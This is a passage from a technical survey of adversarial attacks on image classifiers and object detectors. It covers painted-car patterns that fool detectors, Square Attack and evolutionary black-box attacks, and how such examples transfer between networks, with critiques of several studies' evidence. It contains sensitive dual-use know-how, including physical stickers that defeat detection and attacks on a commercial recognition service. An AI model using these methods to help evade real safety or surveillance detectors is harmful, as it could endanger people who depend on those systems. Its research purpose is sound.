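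*R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs a car from photographs and renders it under different lighting and from different angles and distances. The attack keeps a running score of how well the detector still finds the car in each condition, and tests the difficult conditions more often, which stops easy views from dominating the optimisation. For example, if two conditions had scores of 1 and 2, the attack would select them with probabilities of 27% and 73%.

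Lou and colleagues optimised the paint against YOLOv3 and tested it on seven other models in simulation. The table shows average precision, so lower values in the last column mean a stronger attack.

| Detector | Original car | Painted car |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (source) | 52.51% | 2.27% |
| YOLOX | 73.95% | 3.25% |
| Faster R-CNN | 57.12% | 2.23% |
| Mask R-CNN | 62.70% | 5.65% |
| Deformable DETR | 58.77% | 2.06% |
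| PVT | 73.12% | 25.21% |
| DINO | 89.93% | 74.21% |
| GLIP | 93.87% | 67.49% |

The paint transferred almost perfectly to four of the detectors, less well to PVT, and poorly to DINO and GLIP, which Lou and colleagues classify as vision foundation models. Those two were also the best at detecting the original car. Success against several older detectors is therefore weak evidence that a pattern will fool a stronger one.

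They also printed the pattern on stickers and applied them to a 1:24 model car. In about 1,200 photographs, the stickers lowered YOLOv3's average precision from 91.31% to 28.40%. This test used only YOLOv3, so the result shows that the attack still works when printed and photographed in real light, but not that the printed pattern transfers to other detectors.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, tested transfer with a physical object. They found that patterns made on one detector worked poorly on very different ones, so they optimised theirs on four detectors at once. They chose detectors with different gradients, because those with similar gradients add little new information. Two closely related detectors were much worse source models than two dissimilar ones, and adding a fifth detector barely helped.

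Gradients can also cancel each other out. If one detector's gradient for a patch of paint is +1 and another's is −0.8, their sum is only 0.2, so the patch hardly changes. The attack therefore compares the gradients in small patches and realigns those that conflict before combining them.

On a 1:18 model car, Liu and colleagues lowered the detectors' confidence below 50% in 65.71% of cases for the four source models, 72.76% for other convolutional detectors and 70.63% for other transformers. The source models may have been harder to fool, so the higher rates on unseen detectors do not mean that the attack improved in transfer. Liu and colleagues show confidence scores for the unpainted car in individual photographs but give no overall rate, so it is unclear how often the detectors would have missed the car without the paint. Even so, this is the strongest evidence among these studies that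 one physical pattern can fool detectors it was not made for, although the test used only a model car.

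## Strength and cost compared with gradient attacks

A white-box attacker can use a single gradient to find which way to change every value in the image. An attacker who sees only scores has to discover those directions by trial, and a random change achieves less relative to a gradient step as the image gets larger.

### Why image size matters

If the loss is roughly linear for small changes, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued, it rises by the sum of each pixel's change times its gradient entry. For the four-pixel image with gradient (0.3, −1.2, 0.1, 2.0) and ε = 0.04, FGSM gets every sign right and raises the loss by 0.04 × 3.6 = 0.144. An attacker who guesses the signs picks one of 16 patterns. Half of them lower the loss, and the average size of the change, up or down, is 0.08, or 56% of FGSM's.

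The gap between random patterns and gradient steps widens with the number of input values d. If the gradient entries have an average size of m, FGSM's contributions all add up and raise the loss by εdm. With random signs, most contributions cancel, and if the entries follow a normal distribution around zero, the typical effect is εm√d. A random pattern therefore has about 1/√d of the effect of the gradient step, or 1/55 for a CIFAR-10 image (d = 3,072) and 1/388 for a 224 by 224 ImageNet image (d = 150,528).

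Under the same assumptions, even the best of 10,000 random patterns achieves only about 9% of the gradient step's effect on CIFAR-10 and 1.2% on ImageNet. An attacker can do better by flipping one value at a time and keeping the flips that help. On a perfectly linear loss, this eventually matches FGSM, but it takes one query per value, or about 150,000 queries for the ImageNet image.

Tiling reduces the number of independent choices. With the 7,500 tile values that Meunier and colleagues used, a random pattern could have up to 1/87 of the effect of the gradient step, 4.5 times as much as unstructured noise. This maximum requires all the gradient entries within a tile to be equal. If they are unrelated, they cancel out and tiling has no advantage over unstructured noise. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradients, which is why smaller search spaces work and why random tiled patterns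 fool networks as often as Meunier and colleagues found.

### Square Attack

Square Attack uses the same property of images without fixing a grid in advance. It is a form of random search, a method that Rastrigin introduced in 1963, and it has no population:

1. Start from the original image with random vertical stripes, so that nearly every value has moved by +ε or −ε.
2. Pick a square at a random position.
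3. In each colour channel, shift the whole square by either +2ε or −2ε, then clip every value to within ε of the original.
4. Keep the new image if the margin has fallen. Otherwise discard it, and return to step 2.

The double-sized shift keeps the changes at the edge of the budget. Suppose ε = 0.05 and a pixel value has moved from its original 0.50 to 0.55. Adding 0.10 gives 0.65, which the attack clips back to 0.55, while subtracting 0.10 gives 0.45. The search never queries values in between. Gradient attacks mostly end up at the edge too. Wang and colleagues examined 1,000 adversarial examples made by AutoAttack and found 70.43% of the changes at exactly +ε or −ε.

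The squares shrink on a fixed schedule, so early queries make large changes and later ones make small corrections. On a 224 by 224 image, the squares start at about 50 by 50 pixels and are 3 by 3 after their area has been halved eight times.

Andriushchenko and colleagues explain their choice of a square by how convolutional networks process images. Changed pixels affect a filter most when they fill its whole window. With 36 changed pixels, a 6 by 6 square fully contains a 3 by 3 window at 16 positions, a 4 by 9 rectangle at 14, and a 2 by 18 strip at none.

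Their tests on ResNet-50 support this. When each update changed scattered pixels with independent random signs, the attack took 401 queries on average. Grouping the pixels into squares reduced this to 153, and giving each square a single sign per colour channel reduced it to 73. Rectangles with a single sign per channel took 93, so grouping the pixels matters much more than making each group an exact square.

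Andriushchenko and colleagues also prove that a variant with independent signs converges to a point where the gradient is zero. The proof assumes a smooth loss, shrinking steps and no limit on the size of the change, so it doesn't cover the attack they use. The guarantee weakens as the image size d grows and strengthens with larger squares.

Square Attack has no crossover, swarm or learned distribution, so its results show how well shaped random changes work on their own. If an evolutionary attack needs more queries under the same conditions, its population has provided no advantage. The table compares Square Attack with two of Meunier and colleagues' evolution strategies and with SignHunter, which estimates gradient signs by flipping large groups of values and then smaller ones. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the mean and median queries of successful attacks, at ε = 0.05 with up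 to 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full CMA-ES | 0.8%, 630, 259 | 0.0%, 270, 143 | 0.1%, 219, 107 |
| Diagonal CMA-ES, changes of ±ε only | 2.3%, 424, 20 | 1.2%, 417, 20 | 0.5%, 211, 2 |
| SignHunter | 1.0%, 471, 95 | 0.1%, 129, 39 | 0.3%, 95, 43 |
| Square Attack | 0.3%, 197, 24 | 0.0%, 73, 11 | 0.0%, 31, 1 |

The only result better than Square Attack's is diagonal CMA-ES's median on Inception-v3. The evolution strategy's mean there is twice as high and it fails more often, so it is quick on easy images but slow on the rest.

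### Seven optimizers with default settings

*Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Zarzecki and Arabas, 2026) compared seven population methods on the same task: a genetic algorithm, the grey wolf optimizer, differential evolution, three self-adjusting versions of differential evolution (JADE, SADE and SHADE), and INFO, which moves candidates using weighted averages. All ran with a software library's default settings, a population of 500 and up to 500 iterations, and could change every pixel.

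The objective, which the search should maximise, is

−log p(true class) − α · (L2 length of the change)²

The first term grows as the network's confidence in the correct class falls. The second term, weighted by α, penalizes the size of the change. The table shows success rates on CIFAR-10 with α = 0.1.

| Method | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 2.60% | 61.04% | 97.40% |
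| SHADE | 2.60% | 40.26% | 89.61% |
| JADE | 2.60% | 50.65% | 81.82% |
| Differential evolution | 3.90% | 59.74% | 74.03% |
| SADE | 1.30% | 37.66% | 66.23% |
| Grey wolf | 0.00% | 32.47% | 62.34% |
| INFO | 1.30% | 25.97% | 53.25% |

The high success rates depend on very large perturbations. The usual limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255, or about 0.031, so ε = 0.2 is more than six times as large. At ε = 0.01, about a third of the usual limit, no method's success rate exceeded 4%. Zarzecki and Arabas tested no values between 0.01 and 0.1, so the methods' performance at the usual limit is unknown.

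The sample also seems small. All the CIFAR-10 rates are multiples of about 1.3 percentage points, which suggests 77 images, so 97.40% would be 75 images and 3.90% would be three. The ranking depends on the penalty. With α = 100 and ε = 0.2, grey wolf reached 79.22% and the genetic algorithm only 63.64%.

Without the penalty (α = 0), nearly every success on both datasets came at a count of 1. Zarzecki and Arabas describe this count as the number of queries, but it more likely refers to generations of 500 candidates, because if the methods had tested random candidates one at a time, some images would have needed more than one. Either way, nearly all the successes came from the random starting candidates. On ImageNet at ε = 0.2, differential evolution fooled ResNet-18 on every image this way.

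It is strange that 499 further generations fooled almost no more images, and that a penalty on large changes then raised the genetic algorithm's success rate from 57.14% to 97.40%. Zarzecki and Arabas measure the strength of a change as its L2 length divided by the square root of the number of values. This is ε/√3 for uniform random noise and ε/3 for the average of three random candidates. The average therefore has a strength of 0.033 at ε = 0.1 and 0.067 at ε = 0.2. Without the penalty, grey wolf's successful changes had strengths of 0.034 and 0.066, close to the values for such an average. The grey wolf formula produces a plain average of the three leaders when its random factor A is zero, which normally happens only at the end of a run. The runs without a penalty may therefore have lasted only one iteration, in which case they would not show what the penalty does.

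Random noise is also a strong baseline at large perturbation budgets in other studies. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, found that with a budget of 16/255, Square Attack fooled Inception-v3 on about 35% of ImageNet images with its first query, before it had received any feedback. A success rate is hard to interpret unless the study also reports how often the starting noise succeeds.

Zarzecki and Arabas found ImageNet easier to attack than CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1 and 0.2, and suggest that its larger images and greater number of classes explain this. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of image size by shrinking ImageNet photographs while keeping the same classes. Attacks of every type succeeded less often on the smaller images. This is compatible with the 1/√d argument, which compares a random change with the best possible one. The best possible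 change can do more damage in a larger image because it can alter more values, so a small fraction of its effect may still be enough for an attack to succeed.

### Whether the search has many local optima

A population is most useful when a search can get stuck in local optima, which are solutions that no small change improves. Zarzecki and Arabas used a simple local search to test whether attacks have many of them. The search raises randomly chosen pixel values a little at a time, keeping each step that doesn't lower the objective, until the network makes a mistake. It then lowers each changed value in turn as far as it can without restoring the correct label.

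Zarzecki and Arabas repeated this on each image with different random seeds. The runs altered different pixels and ended with different objective values, although some regions of the image hardly ever changed. They conclude that the problem has many local optima.

But their local search would produce the same pattern on a problem with only one optimum. Suppose a network misclassifies an image whenever the changes to two pixels add up to at least 0.10. The smallest such change in L2 is (0.05, 0.05), and there is no other local optimum. The local search could stop at (0.10, 0), (0.03, 0.07) or many other points, because reducing either value alone would restore the correct label. Different endpoints therefore show that this local search stops before reaching an optimum, which a better search might reach.

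Mądry and colleagues' PGD runs are more informative because PGD adjusts all the pixels together. The runs ended at different images with very similar losses. If most local optima are about equally good, an attacker has little reason to spend extra computation on a population-based search for the best one.

### Gradient attacks at the same budget

Wang and colleagues compared white-box and black-box attacks at ε = 4/255. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack, APGD (a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size) and GreedyPixel all fooled the undefended WideResNet on every image.

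The gap was wider on ImageNet, where AutoAttack succeeded on 100% of images against ResNet-50 and APGD on 99.9%, compared with 60.0% for GreedyPixel. GreedyPixel used an average of 13,152 queries. It used eight queries per pixel, so the limit of 20,000 let it visit only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels. When Wang and colleagues gave it the target's gradient to rank the pixels and removed the query limit, it succeeded on every image. The pixel-by-pixel search can evidently find adversarial examples within this perturbation budget, but ordinary query limits stop it too early.

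The other black-box attacks in the comparison did worse on ImageNet, with success rates between 8.0% and 42.2%. Wang and colleagues included neither Square Attack nor an evolutionary attack, so the results don't show how large the gap is for either.

Gradients also take little computation for anyone who has the weights. Zarzecki and Arabas note that computing a network's gradient takes about as much work as computing its output. On that basis, 40 steps of PGD take roughly as much computation as 80 queries. In Wang and colleagues' tests on ResNet-50, APGD took 2.5 seconds per image and GreedyPixel took 26.1.

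GreedyPixel's one advantage was that its changes were less visible. Its ImageNet images scored 0.0002 on LPIPS, a measure of visible difference where lower is better, compared with 0.0343 for AutoAttack's. GreedyPixel changes one pixel at a time and stops as soon as the attack succeeds, whereas AutoAttack can use the whole budget on every pixel.

Zheng and colleagues looked at why PGD can succeed on an image where NES fails or needs far more queries. All the query attacks needed many queries for images far from the network's decision boundary, where the predicted label changes. They also plotted the paths of the two attacks on three images that were easy, medium and hard to attack. NES moved steadily but imprecisely, while PGD followed a more winding path and could correct its direction near the boundary. Six paths projected into two dimensions are weak evidence, but the explanation fits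 the dimension argument, since NES has to estimate a direction in a very large space from a few samples.

### When gradient-free search is the better tool

Gradient-free search is the obvious choice when the attacker has neither the target's weights nor a similar model, or when the target has no useful gradient. Suya and colleagues point out that estimating a gradient makes no sense for a model that isn't differentiable. A decision tree, for example, gives the same answer until an input crosses a threshold, so an attacker usually learns nothing from a small change to the input.

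The less obvious case is a network whose gradients exist but mislead the attacker. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Square Attack and PGD on several such networks. The first two rows of the table show L2 attacks on a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist L-infinity attacks. The other rows are for clean logit pairing and logit squeezing, two defences that discourage a network from producing extreme scores. The figures are robust accuracy, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

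| Network and budget | PGD, one start | PGD, many starts | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L-infinity training, L2 budget 2.0 | 79.6% | 59.8% | 16.7% |
| MNIST, L-infinity training, L2 budget 2.5 | 69.2% | 36.0% | 2.4% |
| MNIST, clean logit pairing, L-infinity budget 0.3 | 62.4% | 4.1% | 6.1% |
| MNIST, logit squeezing, L-infinity budget 0.3 | 70.6% | 5.0% | 2.6% |
| CIFAR-10, logit squeezing, L-infinity budget 16/255 | 27.0% | 1.7% | 7.2% |

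All these networks looked fairly robust after a single run of PGD, but a single run of Square Attack showed that they were not. Against the two logit defences, PGD did about as well as Square Attack or better when given enough random starts (10,000 on MNIST and 100 on CIFAR-10), whereas Square Attack needed only one run of up to 20,000 queries. In the L2 tests, PGD with 100 random starts still did worse than Square Attack.

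Avoiding the true gradient isn't enough to make an attack strong. At the L2 budget of 2.5, SignHunter left the first network with 94.9% robust accuracy and SimBA left it with 75.8%, so both were far weaker than PGD. Andriushchenko and colleagues say SignHunter failed because it must change every value by the same magnitude, which uses an L2 budget poorly.

Square Attack can also find adversarial examples that white-box attacks miss on networks with stronger defences. On an MNIST network trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, it reduced robust accuracy to 92.58%, compared with 93.33% for the best white-box attack at the time. This took 50 restarts of 20,000 queries each, or up to a million queries per image. Researchers can run that many queries on their own network, but few outsiders could.

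Which method works better also depends on the attacker's goal. Suya and colleagues surveyed 164 black-box attacks and concluded that gradient-free methods tend to work better within a fixed perturbation budget, especially in L-infinity, and that gradient estimation works better for making the change as small as possible. This matches the dimension argument, because in L-infinity an attacker can move every value to the edge of the budget and search only for the signs, but to find the smallest L2 change, the attacker must also search for how far to move each value.

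### Comparing black-box attacks fairly

Zheng and colleagues ran 29 query attacks in a common framework, 16 that use scores and 13 that use only labels. Among the score-based attacks, Square Attack was the best random search, and SignHunter was the best of those that estimate gradients from queries alone. At an L-infinity budget of 32/255 on ImageNet, every score-based attack except NES succeeded on all images, and NES succeeded on 79%. At 1/255, the best success rate was 31%.

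The benchmark includes little evolutionary search. It covers NES and a label-only evolutionary attack, but none of its 16 score-based methods uses a genetic algorithm, differential evolution or particle swarm optimization. It therefore confirms that Square Attack is a strong baseline but does not show how far GenAttack or AdversarialPSO falls behind under identical conditions.

Most methods needed more queries, relative to their success rate, to attack the newer ConvNeXt-T and vision transformer ViT-B/16 than the older ResNet-50 and VGG-19. Much of the evidence for evolutionary attacks comes from the older networks, so the reported query counts probably understate how many queries an attack on a newer network would need.

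Suya and colleagues argue that running time matters as well as query count. They compared an attack based on Bayesian optimization, which builds a statistical model of the scores to choose each query, with faster random searches. When the target returned only labels, Bayesian optimization succeeded more often at low query counts, but the random search RayS succeeded far more often in the same running time. When the target returned all its scores, Square Attack did better on both measures. An attacker who pays for each query might reasonably prefer Bayesian optimization in the label-only case, but an attacker with unlimited access would not.

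They also recommend testing on targeted attacks and robust networks. On easy tasks nearly every attack succeeds, and the differences between them disappear.

MCG, the best score-based attack in Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, also uses a source model, as do the other leading methods. Their lead was greatest when the query or perturbation budget was small. A source model provides a rough gradient without querying the target model, which reduces the disadvantage of searching a large space.

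Comparing such attacks with Square Attack can mislead, because Square Attack normally works without a source model. Suya and colleagues showed this with ODS-RGF, an attack that uses the gradients of four source models. Its developers had reported that it needed fewer queries than Square Attack. Suya and colleagues gave Square Attack the same four models in the simplest way, by making adversarial examples on those models, trying them on the target, and running Square Attack only on the images whose adversarial examples failed to transfer.

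| Attack | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Square Attack alone | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Transfer first, then Square Attack | 100% | 117 |

The combination needed about a twentieth as many queries as Square Attack usually needs, and less than a tenth as many as ODS-RGF. An evolutionary attack could also start from transferred images, so a fair comparison would start both it and the baseline from them.

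## Whether evolved adversarial examples fool other networks

Suya and colleagues' combined attack needed fewer queries because adversarial examples made on one network often fool another. The attack made its transferred images on source models whose gradients the attacker could compute. Whether images found by evolution transfer as well depends partly on why adversarial examples transfer.

### Shared features

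The best-known explanation comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any number f(x) computed from an image x, scaled to average zero over the dataset. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is also robust if this average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to every image.

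Suppose a faint texture is on average 0.01 brighter than usual in photographs of cats and 0.01 darker in photographs of dogs. The texture is useful for telling cats from dogs, but an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.03 can reverse it, so it isn't robust. Training rewards a network for using any useful feature, robust or not. Two networks trained on similar data therefore tend to learn many of the same non-robust features, and a change that reverses them misleads both networks.

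To test this, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues slightly altered each CIFAR-10 training image so that a standard network misclassified it, then relabelled it with that wrong class. They chose the wrong class by a fixed rule, so every dog might be labelled a cat. To a person, all the new labels are wrong. A network trained on these images still classified 43.7% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It must have learned this from the small perturbations, because a network that relied on the visible content would have put the test images in the wrong classes.

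They also trained five architectures on a training set made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture did on ordinary test images after this training, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. Five architectures is a small sample, and those most similar to ResNet-50 could score high on both measures for other reasons.

Some adversarial examples don't rely on shared features. Nakkiran, whose work Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues discuss, constructed perturbations designed not to transfer and could not train a good classifier on them. An evolved example could rely on shared features or not. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes that superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units, causes adversarial examples instead.

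### Aligned gradients

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a formula for how much of an attack's effect carries over. A small change δ raises the target model's loss by about δ · g_t, where g_t is the target's gradient. An attacker with an L2 budget of ε who follows the source model's gradient g_s makes the change δ = ε · g_s / |g_s|. Therefore

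rise in the target's loss ≈ ε · |g_t| · cos(g_s, g_t)

An attacker with the target's own weights would raise its loss by ε · |g_t|, so the cosine of the angle between the two gradients is the share of the white-box effect that transfers. For an image of two pixels, with a source gradient of (3, 4), a target gradient of (0, 5) and a budget of 0.1, the attack changes the pixels by (0.06, 0.08), which raises the target's loss by 0.08 × 5 = 0.4. No change of this length could raise the loss by more than 0.5, so 80% of the effect transfers, which matches the cosine of 0.8.

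The formula leaves out how much the source network's loss depends on its particular training images. If the loss has bumps that a different training sample would not have produced, the attack may end on a bump that is missing from the target network's loss.

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on classifiers that tell handwritten eights from nines, including support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks. Attacks transferred better between models with better-aligned gradients. Attacks made on strongly regularised models, which have smoother losses, also transferred better on average, even when those models had only a fifth of the training data. The results support the formula, but they are weak evidence about transfer rates on ImageNet because the models were small and had only two classes.

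### What the formula predicts for evolved changes

An attack that evolves images using one model's scores selects changes only for their effect on that model, the source. Suppose the change it finds has a cosine similarity of c with the source's gradient and is otherwise random. It then raises the source's loss c times as much as a gradient attack of the same length. The random part has no effect on the target model on average, so the change also raises the target's loss c times as much as the gradient attack does.

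If c = 0.1 and the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0.2, the evolved change has 10% of the greatest possible effect on the source and 2% on the target, compared with 100% and 20% for a gradient attack of the same size. The evolved change should therefore transfer much less. If both attacks instead continue until they have raised the source's loss by the same amount, the evolved change has to be ten times as long as the gradient attack's, and the formula predicts that both will have the same effect on the target.

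Evolved examples could transfer better than this if their changes are not random in other respects. Stripes, squares and tiles may disturb convolutional networks in general, not just the source network. Gu and colleagues describe a gradient attack that aims to improve transfer by making neighbouring pixels change in similar ways. But evolved examples could also transfer worse, because selection over thousands of queries keeps any change that lowers the source network's margin, including one that exploits a quirk of that network.

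Attacks on a few pixels may also transfer less well. Vargas and Su found that a successful colour change usually failed when moved one pixel away on the same network, so it may not suit another network's filters either. Demontis and colleagues found a similar weakness when they transferred attacks to random forests, which combine many decision trees. Attacks that changed almost every pixel fooled the forests easily. The forests were much more robust in malware detection, where the attack changed only a few features and so rarely affected all the trees.

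### How well gradient attacks transfer

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran many transfer attacks under the same conditions, with 1,000 ImageNet-style images, a ResNet-50 as the source model and ε = 16/255. The table shows how often the target models misclassified the altered images. The DiffPure defence uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the perturbation.

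| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% | 19.4% | 15.8% |
| I-FGSM | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 8.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 57.9% | 37.4% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 13.3% |
| VMI-FGSM | 99.6% | 70.8% | 57.3% | 31.9% | 53.5% | 22.9% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% | 70.9% | 41.3% |

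I-FGSM, which is PGD without a random start, fooled the source network, ResNet-50, twice as often as FGSM but transferred less often to every target network in the table. Its ten steps fit the perturbation more closely to ResNet-50. An evolutionary attack that refines an image over many generations could overfit to its source network in the same way.

The other three attacks reduce this overfitting. MI-FGSM adds each new gradient to a decaying sum of the earlier ones, which steadies the attack's direction. VMI-FGSM also averages the gradients of nearby images, and more than doubled MI-FGSM's success against ViT. GRA, a later attack, uses the gradients of nearby images too. NES might benefit in the same way, but only with a much larger σ than in the ImageNet attack described earlier.

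These rates include images that the target model would have misclassified without any attack. One adversarially trained model misclassified 39.7% of the I-FGSM images, 40.0% of the FGSM images and 40.6% of the MI-FGSM images. Since such different attacks produced almost the same rate, the model would probably have made most of these errors without an attack.

Vision transformers such as ViT and Swin are still harder to fool with adversarial examples made on a convolutional network, but the gap is closing. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Liang, Cao and Xiao, 2026) computes gradients on copies of the image distorted as if the camera had moved. For examples made on ResNet-50 and tested on ConViT, another transformer, this raised MI-FGSM's success rate from 13.7% to 49.3%. Elastic warping, which bends straight lines, reached only 23.0%.

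Transfer also depends on direction. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that every attack tested transferred much less from Inception-v3 to the vision transformer ViT-B/16 than in reverse. Gradient alignment alone cannot explain this, because the cosine between the two networks' gradients is the same in both directions. In the formula, the difference would have to come from the size of the target's gradient.

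### BMI-FGSM, which evolves gradient signs

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Adversarial Sample Generation Based on Differential Evolution*, compared the transfer of evolved and gradient-based examples directly. Their attack, BMI-FGSM, is a score-based imitation of MI-FGSM that uses differential evolution to find the direction of each step:

1. Create 100 candidates. Each assigns +1 or −1 at random to every pixel value.
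2. Evolve the candidates for 50 generations on MNIST or 100 on CIFAR-10. To compute a candidate's fitness, shift every pixel value by α in the direction it gives and measure the margin.
3. Move the image itself by a smaller step β in the direction of the best candidate.
4. If the network now makes an error, stop. Otherwise keep the best 20 candidates, replace the other 80 with random ones, reduce α by β, and return to step 2.

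A child takes most of its signs from the formula sign(a + b − c), where a, b and c are three random candidates. The child gets a's sign where b and c have the same sign, because they cancel out, and b's sign where they differ. If all the candidates have the same sign at a pixel, no child can have a different one, which is one reason to add new random candidates after every step.

The trial step α starts at the full budget ε, while the step β is ε/20 on CIFAR-10 and ε/40 on MNIST. The longer trial step helps the search get past small bumps in the loss. On ImageNet, the success rate fell from 98.6% to 70.3% when both steps had the same length, and to zero when the attack kept no candidates from one iteration to the next.

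The attack is slow and needs many queries. On CIFAR-10, each step takes about 10,000 queries. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack took 7.4 minutes per image, compared with less than 0.1 minutes for MI-FGSM. With a limit of 5,000 queries and ε = 0.1, Lin and colleagues still fooled a commercial image-recognition service, Aliyun, on 92% of 25 images.

### BMI-FGSM's transfer rates

The table shows transfer rates for untargeted attacks. The source models were small convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and VGG16 for ImageNet.

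| Dataset and target model | MI-FGSM | BMI-FGSM | ZOO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected network | 30.0% | 38.0% | 3.0% |
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 20.0% | 36.0% | 1.0% |
| CIFAR-10, AllConv | 26.8% | 21.5% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-10, Network in Network | 19.4% | 14.5% | 9.4% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 31.6% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v3 | 11.0% | 28.8% | 37.0% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 37.0% |

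BMI-FGSM transferred better than the white-box MI-FGSM on MNIST and ImageNet, but worse on CIFAR-10. However, it changed the images more on all three datasets. Its average L-infinity perturbation was 0.227 on MNIST, 0.034 on CIFAR-10 and 0.025 on ImageNet, compared with 0.195, 0.020 and 0.003 for MI-FGSM.

The perturbations differ in size because both attacks stop as soon as they change the source model's label. MI-FGSM uses the exact gradient, so it needs only a very small change. On ImageNet, its average change was less than one brightness level of an 8-bit image, while BMI-FGSM's was about eight times as large. The evolved images may therefore have transferred better simply because the attack took longer to fool the source model and changed them more. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that enlarging a perturbation makes it transfer far more often.

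MI-FGSM's results on CIFAR-10 also suggest that larger changes transfer better. Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones, so MI-FGSM took longer to succeed and its average change grew from 0.020 to 0.035. Its transfer rate to AllConv rose from 26.8% to 46.7%. In the benchmark by Wang, Ge and colleagues, which allowed changes as large as 0.063, MI-FGSM fooled Inception-v3 on 37.4% of images, although the source model was different.

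The CIFAR-10 results are the most informative because BMI-FGSM transferred less to all three targets even though the difference in size favoured it. Its targeted transfer rates were 20.1% to 25.4%, compared with 38.3% to 55.2% for MI-FGSM. This fits the prediction that adversarial examples found by an imprecise search on the source network's scores transfer less at equal size.

The ImageNet rates may also be inflated, because Lin and colleagues left out images that the source model misclassified but do not mention leaving out those that the target models misclassified. The percentages fit a sample of 73 adversarial examples, so MI-FGSM's 11.0% would be eight images. The changes are so small that Inception-v3 may have misclassified some or all of those eight even without them.

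On ImageNet, BMI-FGSM's examples transferred better than ZOO's only in targeted attacks, although Lin and colleagues claim the advantage without that restriction. The targeted transfer rates to the two networks were 29.0% and 33.3% for BMI-FGSM, and 25.0% and 31.3% for ZOO. ZOO's targeted attack rarely succeeded, so its rates probably represent four and five images out of 16. In untargeted attacks, ZOO's examples transferred better to both networks.

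### QuEry Attack with larger budgets

Lapid and colleagues tested the transfer of their genetic algorithm, QuEry Attack, on 200 ImageNet images that the source and the target both classified correctly. This removes the problem of ordinary errors. The transfer rate rose steadily with the budget:

| ε | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | VGG-16 to Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| 6/255 | 28.5% | 12.5% |
| 12/255 | 61.5% | 30.0% |
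| 18/255 | 81.5% | 46.5% |
| 24/255 | 90.0% | 59.0% |

A third pair of networks gave similar results, from 13.5% to 67.0%. Lapid and colleagues suggest that attacks transfer well from ResNet-50 to VGG-16 because both use 3 by 3 filters.

The higher rates are weak evidence about the effect of evolution, however, because at these budgets QuEry Attack often succeeded with its first random stripes. At 12/255, those stripes fooled VGG-16 on at least half of the images in the direct attack, and the transfer rate to VGG-16 was at most 11.5 percentage points higher, at 61.5%. At 24/255, a random pattern fooled Inception-v3 on at least half of the images, and the transfer rate was 59.0%.

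Random stripes are also a hard baseline for gradient attacks to beat. At 16/255, MI-FGSM images transferred from ResNet-50 fooled Inception-v3 37.4% of the time, hardly more often than the random stripes of Square Attack's first query did in Suya and colleagues' tests (about 35%), although the two studies used different images.

Selection probably made much difference only at 6/255, where transfer rates were 12.5% to 28.5%. Lapid and colleagues do not report results for random stripes or a gradient attack on the same images.

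### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would use the same source model, images and ε for the evolutionary and the gradient attack, and include only images that the source and all the targets classify correctly. Both attacks would keep lowering the source's margin after their first success, until they had used all their allotted steps or queries. The study would report each attack's success rate on the source and its transfer rate among the images that fooled the source.

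The test would also need a control using random patterns with the same shape and size as the evolved ones. For an attack that evolves tiles, for instance, random full-strength tiles would show how much the target's accuracy drops without any search. It would also help to compare the attacks again at equal source margins. If evolved images transfer less at equal size but equally well at equal margins, as the formula predicts, evolution is a weaker way of following the gradient. If they transfer better at equal margins and also beat random patterns of the same size, evolution has found something that the gradient attack missed.

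Transfer rates should be measured on a large sample of images. A rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points with 73 images, as on ImageNet in the BMI-FGSM study, and about 3 points with 1,000.

The relabelling experiment by Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues could also help explain the result. Researchers could train a network on evolved adversarial examples labelled with the wrong classes and test it on ordinary images. If the network did well, the evolved changes would contain useful features, but if it learned nothing, they would be more like Nakkiran's non-transferable perturbations.

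None of the studies above meets all these conditions. Nguyen and colleagues' earlier test on a second network doesn't either, because they evolved images from scratch rather than making size-limited changes to an original image.

### Evolving one pattern for many images

An attack can also evolve a universal perturbation, a single noise pattern that an attacker can add to any image. Because the pattern has to work on many images, it cannot depend on the details of one, and that might also help it fool other networks.

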